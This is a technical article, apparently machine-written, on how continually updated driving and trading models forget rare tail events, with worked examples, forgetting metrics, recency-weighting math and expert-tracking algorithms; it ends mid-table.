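# Forgetting of Rare Events by Continually Updated Driving and Trading Models

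## What it means for an updated model to forget a rare event

Companies keep updating the machine-learning models in automated vehicles and trading systems because roads, traffic and prices change, and a model that is never retrained gradually becomes less accurate. Continual update means training a model already in use on newly gathered data, either on the device or offline before a release. Most of the new data come from ordinary operation and may contain no tail events, which are situations that occur rarely in routine operation and in which an error causes severe harm or financial loss. Training on such data can make the model worse at handling those situations. Forgetting here means that a model performs measurably worse at something after an update than it did before.

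Two invented cases show the pattern. In the first, a driving model comes up behind a car that has broken down on the hard shoulder at night, with its driver standing next to it. The model slows and moves over a lane. Its developer then trains it further on three months of motorway logs. In those logs, almost every stationary object at the road's edge is a sign, a barrier or an empty maintenance truck, and the human drivers whom the model imitates pass them all without slowing. The updated model gives a smoother ride, but when the developer replays the breakdown, the model no longer slows down.

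In the second case, a model trades corporate bonds. Its original training data included a funding squeeze, from which it learned to sell when the gap between buying and selling prices widens across many bonds at once. The firm retrains it on the past year, a calm one in which such gaps narrowed again within the hour and buying while they were wide made money. Profits rise for some months, but when another squeeze much like the first arrives, the updated model buys instead of selling.

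The new data was correct, since drivers should hold their speed past a crash barrier. The damage comes from interference, the change that training on one situation causes in the model's output on another. In the IBM explainer *What is catastrophic forgetting?*, Belcic and Stryker credit Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen with first observing, in 1989, that neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones in sequence. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting.

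The mechanism fits in one line of calculus. A network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Write $L(x)$ for its error on situation $x$. A training step on a routine situation $x_n$, with step size $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(x_n)$, and for small steps the error on a rare situation $x_r$ then changes by about

$$\Delta L(x_r) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L(x_r)\cdot\nabla L(x_n).$$

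Training on routine data also improves the model's handling of a rare case if the gradients for the two point in roughly the same direction, but makes it slightly worse with every step if they point in opposite directions. As long as the rare case is somewhere in the training data, its own gradient counteracts the damage once its error grows. If the rare case is removed, nothing corrects the damage, and the training error doesn't reveal it because that error is measured only on the new data. The word "catastrophic" can be misleading for tail events, since the model may lose only one reaction in one kind of scene and keep everything else.

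### Failures that look like forgetting

An updated model has forgotten a rare event if it fails a case that the previous version passes and the right answer has stayed the same. To test this, an investigator needs the deployed checkpoint, which is the saved version of the model in service before the update, and a recording or simulation of the case that both versions can run. The updated model's failure alone does not show forgetting, because the deployed checkpoint might fail too.

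If the deployed checkpoint also fails, the model never had the competence to lose, and the failure is due to novelty, which is common, rather than forgetting. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that every dataset is finite and that vehicles on real roads inevitably meet road layouts, behaviours and rules missing from their training data. A single pass by the deployed checkpoint is weak evidence of forgetting, because it may have been luck. A more careful test varies the case (the person stands a metre further out, the car arrives faster) and compares how often the deployed checkpoint and the updated model pass.

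Drift is a change in the event itself that makes the old answer wrong. For example, when an exchange introduces automatic trading halts, it changes what a sensible model should do in a crash. To test for drift, the investigator runs the deployed checkpoint on the archived version of the event, scored by the old right answer, and on the present version, scored by the new one. Under drift, the checkpoint passes the first and fails the second. An updated model that fails the archived version may then have learned exactly what its developer wanted. The test requires someone who can state the right answer today. That is easy for a person on the hard shoulder, but it can be close to guesswork for a kind of market crash that has not recurred in fifteen years. In that case, there may be no clear way to settle whether a trading model forgot the event or adapted to the change.

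Regulators already draw part of this distinction. A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles circulated a draft in May 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulation, the draft lists distribution shift among the risks of data management and concept drift among the risks of operation. Distribution shift usually means a change in the mix of situations a model meets, and concept drift a change in the right response to them. A model can forget a rare event without either of these changes, because updating alters the model itself.

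A model overreacts to a recent shock when the update data contain a rare event, rather than lacking one, and that event has too much influence. For example, a developer might train heavily on one collision with a pedestrian, and its cars begin to brake for bus shelters. Or a fund might retrain its model the week after a crash, and the model stays out of the market for a year. This also fits the bare definition of forgetting as a loss of earlier performance, since the old driving model passed bus shelters without trouble. But here the model fails in routine cases, by responding as if they resembled the shock. To test for overreaction, developers can retrain the model without the shock, keep everything else equal, and see whether it handles routine cases well again. To test for a forgotten tail event, they can put the old event back into the training data and see whether the old reaction returns.

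### How updates reach cars and trading desks

A car could adjust its own weights as it drives. This arrangement would carry the greatest risk of forgetting, since a single car may go years without a tail event and nobody compares each night's version with the previous one. Motoring and industry bodies have long been wary of it. The FIA (2021), the international federation of motoring organisations, demanded a ban: "Self-learning functions in operation not allowed". GlobalAutoRegs records that at about the same time a participant in the UN working party on automated vehicles named continuous learning in the individual vehicle, as opposed to the whole fleet, as an open regulatory issue. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association, OICA, sided with the FIA. OICA's expert agreed that a new version of AI software relevant to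 a vehicle's approval needs approval before deployment. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union wanted such software "frozen and tested" first.

In June 2024 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation turned some of these consultation positions into guidance. Under it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), manufacturers should validate AI systems before deployment, and software updates should not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The UN working group's draft of April 2026 notes that current rules may need evaluation to deal with how AI is tested and updated. On 22 October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a lifecycle-based system of oversight that would, in GlobalAutoRegs' wording, avoid "re-approval of model updates". If regulators adopted such a system, manufacturers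 would presumably have to search for forgotten cases in their own release process. A UN regulation on the approval of automated driving systems is still a draft. Under a United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026.

All of this favours offline retraining followed by a fleet release. The developer gathers logs, trains a candidate away from the road, tests it and sends it to every car. The main advantage is that someone can run the old and new versions side by side before release. How much the candidate has probably forgotten depends on what went into its training. Wang and colleagues describe a cycle in which the system flags unfamiliar situations, stores and labels them, and adds them to a growing database, so that old rare cases stay in. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark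 for updates of driving models, simulates a riskier procedure in which a deployed checkpoint is fine-tuned on one group of newly logged scenes after another, with none of its original training data stored. From the outside, both procedures would look like a new version arriving in the car. Neither account comes from a company describing its own fleet, and Li and colleagues built their stream of scenes from a public dataset, without real fleet data or chronology.

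Trading desks update their models on shorter cycles, though firms seldom publish their schedules. In daily recalibration, a firm keeps the form of the model and refits a few quantities, such as volatilities and correlations, to recent prices, so the model has little structure to lose. But the refitted values follow the market within days, and after a calm month any allowance for a crisis has to come from the parts of the model that recalibration doesn't change. In periodic retraining on a rolling window, the firm refits the whole model every month or quarter on, for example, the last three years of data. A crisis then drops out of the training data on a predictable date. A regime is a period in which market or traffic data follow roughly stable statistical patterns. If the window is shorter than the current regime, the model trains on that regime only.

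The rolling window is one form of recency weighting, which means giving newer data more influence. Another is to use weights that decay with age. A third, less obvious form is to train on the new data last, as *ContinualDrive* does in its fine-tuning. It doesn't explicitly weight the data, but the last updates to the shared model weights come from the latest group.

### Measuring what an update removed

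Suppose a developer has 100 test cases each from motorways, junctions and car parks, and updates a driving model on new logs from each setting in turn.

| Cases passed | Motorway | Junction | Car park | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed checkpoint | 90 | 80 | 70 | 240 |
| After motorway update | 86 | 79 | 70 | 235 |
| After junction update | 85 | 82 | 71 | 238 |
| After car-park update (final model) | 86 | 82 | 72 | 240 |
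| Pass-to-fail cases, deployed to final | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Fail-to-pass cases, deployed to final | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Research on continual learning commonly uses backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks between the moment each was learned and the end of training. With $Q(i,j)$ for the score on task $j$ after update $i$, and $K$ updates in all,

$$\mathrm{BWT}=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\bigl[Q(K,j)-Q(j,j)\bigr].$$

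In the table, the motorway and junction scores are the same at the end as they were just after their respective updates, at 86 and 82, so backward transfer is zero.

Comparison with the deployed checkpoint gives a different picture. The final model passes four fewer motorway cases than the version it replaces. Those four went missing during the motorway update itself, before backward transfer starts counting. (Training on motorway logs can lower a motorway score if the logs are all routine and some of the test cases are not.) Li and colleagues put the relation into an identity,

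$$\Delta_{\mathrm{fin}}=\Delta_{\mathrm{end}}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\mathrm{BWT},$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{fin}}$ is the average change from the deployed checkpoint to the final model and $\Delta_{\mathrm{end}}$ the average change already present when each task had just been learned. The gap is real in their data: for one of their two planners backward transfer was −0.007, indistinguishable from zero, while the final models trailed the deployed one by 0.135 on a driving score that runs from 0 to 1.

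Even the comparison with the deployed checkpoint shows no net change when the developer averages over all 300 cases, because the model passes 240 before the update and 240 after. Only the bottom two rows show that fifteen cases went from pass to fail while fifteen others went from fail to pass. If the nine motorway losses included every recording of a person beside a stopped car at night, and the gains were tidier parking, the average would be the same, and so would the result of a statistical test of whether losses outnumber gains. Li and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in their simulations, where one planner lost 116 passes and gained 117 over 576 comparisons on groups learned earlier.

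*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a pass-to-fail case a "negative flip" and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Here it is 15 out of 300, or 5%. Negative flips can occur even without new data. As a control, the researchers trained one image classifier twice, on identical data with an identical design, so that only chance differed between the runs. The error rate barely changed, from 30.24% to 30.29%, yet the first model was right and the second wrong on 6.44% of all test images. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, about 21% of the images would have flipped this way, so the models did share most of their mistakes.

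A count of scenarios that went from pass to fail doesn't by itself show that recent data caused the failures. Li and colleagues found that two runs of the same update procedure, differing only in the random seed, disagreed on between 4 and 13 of 56 driving scenarios, and they advise comparing any count with that variation. For the nighttime breakdown scenario, the developer would repeat the update with several seeds. If the model fails with every seed, the cause is systematic; if it fails with only one, the failure may be chance. This distinction matters for explaining the failure and choosing a remedy, but much less for the release decision, because a car that has stopped slowing for people on the hard shoulder should stay off the road either way.

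The size of the test set and the kind of test also affect every number above. Li and colleagues calculate that a comparison using 56 scenarios would reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 to 0.17 in the driving score. Three recordings of a rare event are too few for a useful average. Open-loop testing scores the model's output against recorded data, while closed-loop testing lets the model's actions change what happens next in a simulation. The two can lead to different conclusions about whether an update helped. A trading backtest on historical prices is usually open loop in this sense, because the model's orders do not change the recorded prices.

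### Adapting against retaining

A developer can always bring the negative flip rate to zero by shipping the old model again, as Yan and colleagues remark, but then nothing improves. Letting a new model adapt more freely to new data risks losing some of the old model's abilities. The size of this tradeoff depends on the case. Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the images the old model had got right. New failures fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of the test set, while the overall error rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. However, both models had trained on the same images, so the new one did not have to adapt to changed conditions.

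*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method by Xie and colleagues, who treat the trade-off as minimising the new model's error under the constraint that the negative flip rate stays at zero or below a set limit. For tail events, the limit would have to apply to the rare cases separately, because a 1% limit over 300 mixed cases permits three new failures, and all three could involve the person on the hard shoulder. Applying the constraint also requires having the rare cases when training starts, which depends on how the developer selects and weights past data.

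## How weighting recent data erases rare events

A sliding window gives full weight to the latest $W$ observations and none to older ones.

Exponential weighting makes the loss gradual. An observation $k$ steps old counts $\lambda^k$ times as much as the newest one, where the decay factor $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights add up to

$$1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\lambda},$$

so the entire past counts for as much as $1/(1-\lambda)$ fresh observations. This number is the effective memory. The half-life $h$ is the age at which an observation has lost half its weight, and solving $\lambda^h=0.5$ gives

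$$h=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\lambda}.$$

| Decay factor (daily data) | Effective memory | Half-life | Weight left after 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 17 days | 11 days | 2 in 10 million |
| 0.97 | 33 days | 23 days | 5 in 10,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 69 days | 8% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 693 days | 78% |

The value 0.94 is familiar from finance. The bank J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its method for measuring market risk, in 1994, and Mina and Xiao (2001), in *Return to RiskMetrics*, list exponentially weighted volatility as one of the model's two basic assumptions. The Python package arch uses 0.94 as the default in its RiskMetrics process, which updates the estimated variance $\sigma^2$ each day from the previous day's return $\epsilon$:

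$$\sigma_t^2=\lambda\sigma_{t-1}^2+(1-\lambda)\epsilon_{t-1}^2.$$

Suppose a market that normally moves by 1% a day falls by 10%. The next day, the formula gives a volatility of 2.6%. If the market immediately returns to 1% daily moves, the estimate falls to 1.13% after fifty days, and after a year the crash has no visible effect on it. This matters for any margin model that uses such weights. Mina and Xiao themselves call stress testing a necessary complement to the statistical model.

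### The chance that the data hold no crash

If an event has probability $p$ at each step, and steps are independent, a window of $W$ steps contains no such event with probability $(1-p)^W$. For a crash that happens on average once in 2,500 trading days, or about ten years, the probability that a 500-day window contains no crash is $0.9996^{500}$, or about 82%. A window would need to cover about 7,500 trading days, or thirty years, to have a 95% chance of containing at least one crash.

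One violent day makes another more likely in the following weeks, though, so crashes are not independent. Suppose the same number of crash days comes in short bursts of five. A burst then starts only once in 12,500 days, and the chance that a 500-day window contains no crash rises to 96%.

At the same time, clustering reduces the share of crash days with no earlier crash in the training window from 82% to about 19%. Four of every five crash days now follow another within days, so a model that the firm refits daily has a recent example to learn from. Almost all the failures occur on the first day of a burst, when the firm still holds the positions it built up during the calm period. If the firm retrains monthly, the whole burst may pass before the model is updated.

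### Interference does not depend on time

The volatility formula depends only on its weighted data, so a crash that has lost its weight no longer affects the estimate. But a neural network that continues training from the deployed checkpoint still holds what it learned from the crash in its parameters, and can keep it indefinitely unless later training changes them in a way that erases it.

A model with two inputs is enough to show this. The model predicts $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is its weight vector. The routine case $x_n$ and the tail case $x_r$ are vectors of length 1, and their inner product $c$ measures how much they overlap, from 0 if they have nothing in common to 1 if they are identical. The deployed checkpoint gets both cases right. Then the right answer for the routine case shifts by $\delta$ while the one for the tail case stays the same, and the developer trains only on routine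 data.

Every gradient step now adds some multiple of $x_n$ to the weights. Training stops when the routine prediction has moved by $\delta$, and because $x_n$ has length 1, the total change in the weights is $\delta x_n$. The tail prediction therefore moves by

$$\delta x_n\cdot x_r=c\,\delta.$$

With $c=0.6$ and $\delta=1$, the tail prediction is now wrong by 0.6, although none of the training data concerned the tail event.

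The result doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Ten years of routine training leave the tail prediction intact if the routine answer never shifts. If it shifts by 1, the damage is complete once the model fits the new routine data, which may take an afternoon, and another ten years of training do no further damage.

The model could have given both answers correctly. Changing the weights by $1.5625\,(x_n-0.6\,x_r)$ would have produced the new routine answer without altering the tail prediction. But that change has length 1.25, and the harmful one has length 1. Gradient descent in a linear model makes the shortest change that fits the data, and the harmful change fits when the data omit the tail case. Replay would supply that case.

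The earlier gradient formula for interference assumes plain gradient steps. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) derives a version for Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. It splits the change in loss on already mastered material into one term per weight. Some terms reduce that loss and others increase it, so the proposed method updates only the weights whose terms don't increase it. Developers need the mastered material to identify those weights, so the method can't protect a rare case if they didn't keep its data.

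### Similarity and recurrence in linear models

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022), by Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, analyzes forgetting in linear models that learn one task after another. It gives the example of a pedestrian detector that developers train in one country, then ship to the next. The model fits each task perfectly before moving on and is never retrained on earlier data. The analysis assumes that one set of weights of limited size could solve all the tasks, so the tasks never contradict each other.

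Under that assumption, two tasks cause no forgetting, whatever their labels, exactly when every principal angle between their inputs is either 0 or 90 degrees. (Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to larger sets of directions.) When each task is a single input, the largest possible squared error on the first task after training on the second is

$$c^2(1-c^2),$$

which is zero for identical inputs and for unrelated ones, and largest at an angle of 45 degrees.

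This looks inconsistent with the two-input example, in which the damage keeps growing with $c$. The results differ because a single set of modest weights can't give very different answers to nearly identical inputs, so when $c$ is close to 1, the second task can only require a small shift $\delta$. Some tail events probably violate that assumption. For a driving model, a person standing next to a stopped car at night may produce input much like a barrier's, but the right reaction is completely different, so the overlap and the shift can both be large.

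Similarity between tasks is also a poor guide to forgetting on its own. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) reports that earlier experiments had consistently found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. However, *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) describes a four-task case in which making some tasks less similar reduces forgetting. According to *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the effect of similarity also depends on how many more parameters the model has than it needs. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents that learn by trial and error, found no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself. A developer who tested only the rare cases that most resemble the new logs could therefore miss many of the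 cases the model has forgotten.

Whether a task recurs affects forgetting more reliably. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the model sees each task once and forgets nearly everything about most of them. If the tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order, forgetting shrinks towards zero, even without measures to prevent it. For $d$ input dimensions and $k$ training rounds in random order, the expected forgetting is at most about $9d/k$. In *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification*, Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) reach a similar conclusion for classifiers that train for a fixed number of steps on each task, with forgetting within a cycle falling roughly as $1/J^2$ after $J$ cycles. They give seasonal financial data as an example of a cycle and driving in randomly recurring environments as an example of random order.

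But in both random-order results, every task is equally likely to come next. That is reasonable for rain, darkness or the end of a financial quarter, but not for a funding squeeze, which may return after hundreds of updates or not at all. The results on tasks seen once are more relevant to a funding squeeze.

Theory also supports the point about time. *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) studies a model trained with one pass over each task's data and measures forgetting by how far the weights move from the best weights for each earlier task. For one class of well-behaved losses, the paper's upper bound on forgetting has two parts. As the amount of data per task grows, the part caused by differences between tasks approaches twice the average squared distance between the old tasks' best weights and the last task's, while the part caused by noise in the data keeps growing. Actual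 forgetting may be much smaller than this bound. In the paper's experiments with neural networks, less data per task went with better backward transfer.

### Weight decay adds a time limit

Developers often use weight decay, which shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step, mainly to stop the network from fitting noise. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\omega$, weight decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\omega$ at each step.

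Now take the two-input model with $c=0$, so that routine training has no effect on the tail prediction. Weight decay still does. After $k$ steps, the tail prediction has shrunk to

$$(1-\eta\omega)^k$$

of its original size. This is exponential weighting again, with decay factor $1-\eta\omega$ and an effective memory of $1/(\eta\omega)$ steps. With $\eta=0.0001$ and $\omega=0.1$, half the tail prediction has gone after about 69,000 steps. Decay shrinks the routine prediction too, but the routine data keep restoring it, whereas nothing restores what only the tail case supported. With $c=0.6$, the tail prediction ends up near 0.6 times the routine answer. If the routine answer is "don't brake", or zero, the model eventually stops braking for the tail case as well.

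*How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024) shows that the equivalence holds for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, so the trained weights are an exponential moving average of past updates. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured how well this average predicts forgetting. They mixed benchmark questions into the training text of a small language model, some of them 144 times, and afterwards trained it only on fresh text. Seeing the questions greatly raised the model's scores on them, but the advantage disappeared completely after the model had trained on five times as much fresh text as is usual for a model of its size.

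Stronger weight decay made the model forget sooner. But it always forgot faster than the moving average implied, and it forgot even without weight decay, so interference must also cause some of the forgetting. For OLMo-7B, a larger language model, the same calculation suggests that the direct contribution of the first 40% of training has vanished by the end.

When Bordt and colleagues repeated the same text instead of supplying fresh text, forgetting levelled off before it was complete. Routine driving logs and market data are always fresh, the condition in which the model forgot more. The model also remembered questions best when they had appeared at intervals throughout training, whereas rare events tend to come in bursts. However, the researchers tested only benchmark questions, and their models forgot the answers to particular texts. A driving model's reaction to a breakdown may well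 be just as fragile if it rests on three recordings, but braking for pedestrians in general is reinforced by every day's driving and should last much longer.

The data a model trains on last does not always influence it most. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) tested finished language models on their own training data in the original order. The models did no better on the earliest batches than on text they had never seen, even though the kind of text never changed during training. But models whose step size was cut to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training did best on batches from before the cut. Fine-tuning with very small steps therefore gives the latest logs less influence than their place at the end of training suggests, and presumably does less damage to older skills.

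### Why the average hides the damage

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is a tail event, and an update raises the loss on it from 1 to 1,000. The average loss over all scenes goes up by

$$\frac{1{,}000-1}{100{,}000}\approx 0.01.$$

If the loss on routine cases was 1 and the same update lowers it by 2%, the overall average falls from 1 to 0.99. A developer who chooses the version with the lower average will therefore release the one that fails in the tail event.

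The developer usually won't see the rise of 0.01. By the formula for empty windows, a test set of 20,000 randomly chosen scenes has an 82% chance of containing no such event. Distinguishing the rise from chance would take about 400,000 scenes, only about four of which would contain the event. Testing the model separately on a hundred variations of the event would show the failure immediately.

A loss of 1,000 is also a high assumption, because the loss of a driving model that imitates people typically measures how far its path lies from the human driver's. If the car passes a breakdown two metres too close, the loss reflects that distance, not how serious it would be to hit someone. If the loss rises from 1 to 4 rather than to 1,000, the average rises by 0.00003.

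The same fraction weakens the correction during training. If the developer leaves the tail event in the data at its natural frequency, its gradient has a weight of one in 100,000. In the two-input example with a step size of 0.1, training would eventually correct the tail error, but removing nearly two thirds of it would take about 1.6 million steps.

### When old data should go

Recency weighting is useful because old data mislead a model when the right answers change. In the standard analysis, an estimate from the last $k$ steps has two sources of error. The error from noise shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, while the error from stale data can grow to about $k\Delta$ if the true value drifts by up to $\Delta$ per step. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) puts the best compromise at a window of about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ steps, with an error of about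 $\Delta^{1/3}$.

For $\Delta=0.001$, leaving out constants, the best window is 100 steps, and noise and staleness contribute about 0.1 each. A developer who insisted on keeping 10,000 steps would cut the noise to 0.01 but could be wrong by 10 because of staleness. (Exponential weights with $\lambda=0.94$ give an average about as noisy as a window of 32 days, so they suit faster drift.)

A developer can choose a window nearly as well without knowing $\Delta$ in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) describes a procedure that picks the window from the data and guarantees an error within a constant factor of the best window's guarantee. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) extends the approach to quantiles, such as the loss that a portfolio exceeds on one day in a hundred.

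Experiments show the same trade-off. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested windows of 100 to 2,000 observations. The largest window adapted most slowly after a change but ended up more accurate than the smallest. In *Learning the importance of training data under concept drift*, Jain and Shenoy (2024) trained two classifiers on about 39 million photographs from ten years, one on each month in turn and the other on everything in random order. The first had forgotten much of the early material by the end of training. But when both were tested on later photographs without further updates, the first one's accuracy fell more slowly because forgetting had made it less dependent on outdated pictures.

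The best window for routine data is far too short for rare events. A 100-day window contains, on average, 0.04 of a once-in-ten-years crash. Suppose the firm wants to estimate how often crashes happen, and that this frequency drifts by up to 0.1% of its value per day. Only crashes count as observations, so the relative noise is $1/\sqrt{pk}$, and the best window is longer by a factor of $p^{-1/3}$, or about 14. Even that window, about 1,400 days, would contain only about half a crash on average. With drift that fast, no window will produce a useful estimate, and the firm needs to use evidence from other markets, older history, or its own judgement.

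Some evidence suggests that old extremes stay useful after conditions change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), on predicting extreme interference in wireless networks, compared two responses to a detected change. One discarded all data from before the change and was designed to give discarding every advantage. The other kept the old data, sorted them into new bins, and did better. Radio interference is very different from road accidents and market crashes, so the result would need to be replicated in those areas.

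A model should forget some of what it has learned about tail events. For example, a model that traded while a central bank defended a fixed exchange rate may have learned to bet that the bank would succeed whenever the currency neared its limit. That strategy will lose money once the bank lets the currency float.

The two-input example gives a rule for deciding whether to train on an archived tail case. If the right answer for that case has moved by $d$ since it was recorded, a model trained only on recent routine data is wrong by $|d-c\delta|$, while a model also trained on the archived case, with its old answer, is wrong by $|d|$. With $c\delta=0.6$, the archived case helps if $d$ is below 0.3, including when the right answer has not moved or has moved in the opposite direction to the interference. Above 0.3, recent data alone do better. When $d$ is exactly 0.6, they give the right answer,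 because the interference shifts the model's answer by the same amount as the right answer moved. A new camera that shifts all its readings by a similar amount would have an effect like this.

Old recordings of a person on the hard shoulder should stay in the data, because $d$ is zero. For quantities that a firm observes every day, such as spreads and ordinary volatility, recent data usually work better, because even a short window contains plenty of observations. Market crashes are a harder case, since $d$ may be large and the firm can't measure it until the next crash.

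A developer can reduce the weight of old training examples at different rates. Jain and Shenoy trained a second model to set the rate for each photograph, which raised accuracy on later photographs by up to 15% in relative terms. But the second model learns these rates from accuracy on future data, and the method is designed to accept lower accuracy on old material that is unlikely to return. If applied to prices, it would probably reduce the weight of a crash quickly unless another crash fell within the period used for scoring.

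## What online-learning theory says about remembering

A firm can run several models side by side, some trained on calm periods and others on old crises, and shift its reliance between them as results come in. It then doesn't have to settle on one training window. Mathematicians study this arrangement as prediction with expert advice. An "expert" is any predictor, such as a model, a fixed rule or a single share. In each round, an algorithm known as the learner receives the predictions of $n$ experts and combines them using weights that add up to 1. Once the outcome is known, the learner adjusts the weights according to how much each expert lost. Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator, which is an expert or a sequence of experts picked in hindsight. The theory's guarantees about regret hold for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary chooses.

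With $\ell_i$ for the loss of expert $i$ in the latest round, the standard update is

$$\dot w_i=\frac{w_i e^{-\ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j e^{-\ell_j}}.$$

Investing is the simplest example. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) treats each share as an expert whose loss is minus the logarithm of its return. The weights are then the fractions of a portfolio held in each share, and price changes update them without any trading. An investor who splits a sum equally among $n$ shares and never trades afterwards ends up with at least $1/n$ of what the whole sum would have become in the best share. Because the loss is logarithmic, the regret against the best single share is at most $\ln n$.

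### A calm expert and a crisis expert

Suppose one expert is right in calm markets, a second is right in crises, and a third is always wrong. Each day the right expert loses nothing and the other two lose 1 each. (For an investor, a loss of 1 is a fall of 63%, which is far too large for an ordinary day but keeps the arithmetic simple.) A crisis lasts 20 days, 480 calm days follow, and then a second crisis begins.

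By then the crisis expert has lost 480 in total and the calm expert 20. The crisis expert's weight is therefore $e^{-460}$ times the calm expert's, or about $10^{-200}$, and the two weights would take 460 days of crisis to become equal. If the second crisis also lasts 20 days, the learner relies on the calm expert throughout.

The learner still has very low regret against the single best expert, the calm one. That expert loses 40 over the whole period, and the learner loses at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, more. But a comparator that switched between the two experts would have lost nothing. The crisis expert loses its influence because there were so many calm days. Recency weighting is not the cause, since the learner counts every past day in full.

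### Fixed Share and mixing past posteriors

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder standard, the best sequence of experts with $k$ switches. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, adds a second step to the update. It takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among all the experts:

$$w_i=(1-\alpha)\,\dot w_i+\frac{\alpha}{n}.$$

*Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, 2012) compares this step to a weak restart. With $\alpha=0.01$, the crisis expert starts the second crisis with 0.5% of the weight and has more than half after five days.

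An equal division becomes less useful as the number of experts grows, and it gives an expert that handled the last crisis no larger a share than one that has never been right. In 2000 Yoav Freund asked whether a learner could do better if the comparator keeps returning to a small pool of $m$ experts out of the $n$. He knew of one way, which was to run Fixed Share separately on every possible pool. But 20,000 experts form about 1.3 trillion pools of three, which would require about 4 trillion weights at three per pool.

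Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, found an efficient answer. For logarithmic loss the standard update is Bayes' rule, so the weights after each round are a posterior. Their learner brings back a little of all its earlier posteriors. In the simplest version, it divides the fraction $\alpha$ according to their average:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,\dot w_t+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{t}\sum_{q=0}^{t-1}\dot w_q,$$

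where $\dot w_q$ is the list of weights after round $q$ and $\dot w_0$ gives every expert the same weight. An expert that once dominated keeps a place in the average. The learner needs to store only the current weights and that average.

| Update, with $\alpha=0.01$ | Crisis expert's weight as the second crisis starts (3 experts) | Crisis days until it has most of the weight (3 experts) | The same with 20,000 experts |
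|---|---|---|---|
| Standard update only | about $10^{-200}$ | about 460 | about 460 |
| Fixed Share | 0.5% | 5 | 14 |
| Mixing past posteriors | 0.08% | 7 | about 7 |

With three experts, Fixed Share is quicker than averaging past posteriors because it gives the crisis expert a third of the redistributed weight, whereas the average gives it only about 5%. With 20,000 experts, Fixed Share takes nearly three times as long, but the delay with past posteriors hardly changes. Ten times as many calm days would add two or three days to the delay with past posteriors, because the crisis expert's average weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the time that has passed.

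Bousquet and Warmuth tested their method, which mixes in past posteriors to remember experts that did well earlier, on artificial data with 20,000 experts. Three of these took turns being the best for 200 rounds at a time. The standard update "gets stuck" with the first good expert. Fixed Share recovered after every switch with about the same extra loss each time, whereas their method had less extra loss when an earlier expert became the best again. In a second test, ten experts took turns in a cycle that ran three times. Their method did slightly worse than Fixed Share during the first cycle, when every good expert was new, but better in the later cycles, when earlier experts returned.

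Their test with short episodes is closer to a market crisis. Two experts alternated as the best one, the first for 200 rounds at a time and the second for 50. Fixed Share never caught up within the short episodes, and did worse than the standard update, which in effect treated them as noise. When the learner mixed in past posteriors, the second expert's weight rose a little with each episode, but the learner needed about five episodes before it could switch in time, or about fifty years if crises come ten years apart.

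### What recurrence saves

The table gives upper bounds on regret over $T$ rounds for logarithmic loss, where $n$ is the number of experts, $k$ the number of switches in the comparator and $m$ the number of different experts it uses. For squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, all the bounds are half as large. The last column applies the bounds to a comparator that alternates between two experts, with the values of $n$, $T$ and $k$ that Robinson and Herbster use in their comparison.

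| Method | Upper bound on regret | $n=500{,}000$, $T=4{,}000$, $k=40$, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed Share | $(k+1)\ln n+k\ln\frac{T-1}{k}+k$ | 762 |
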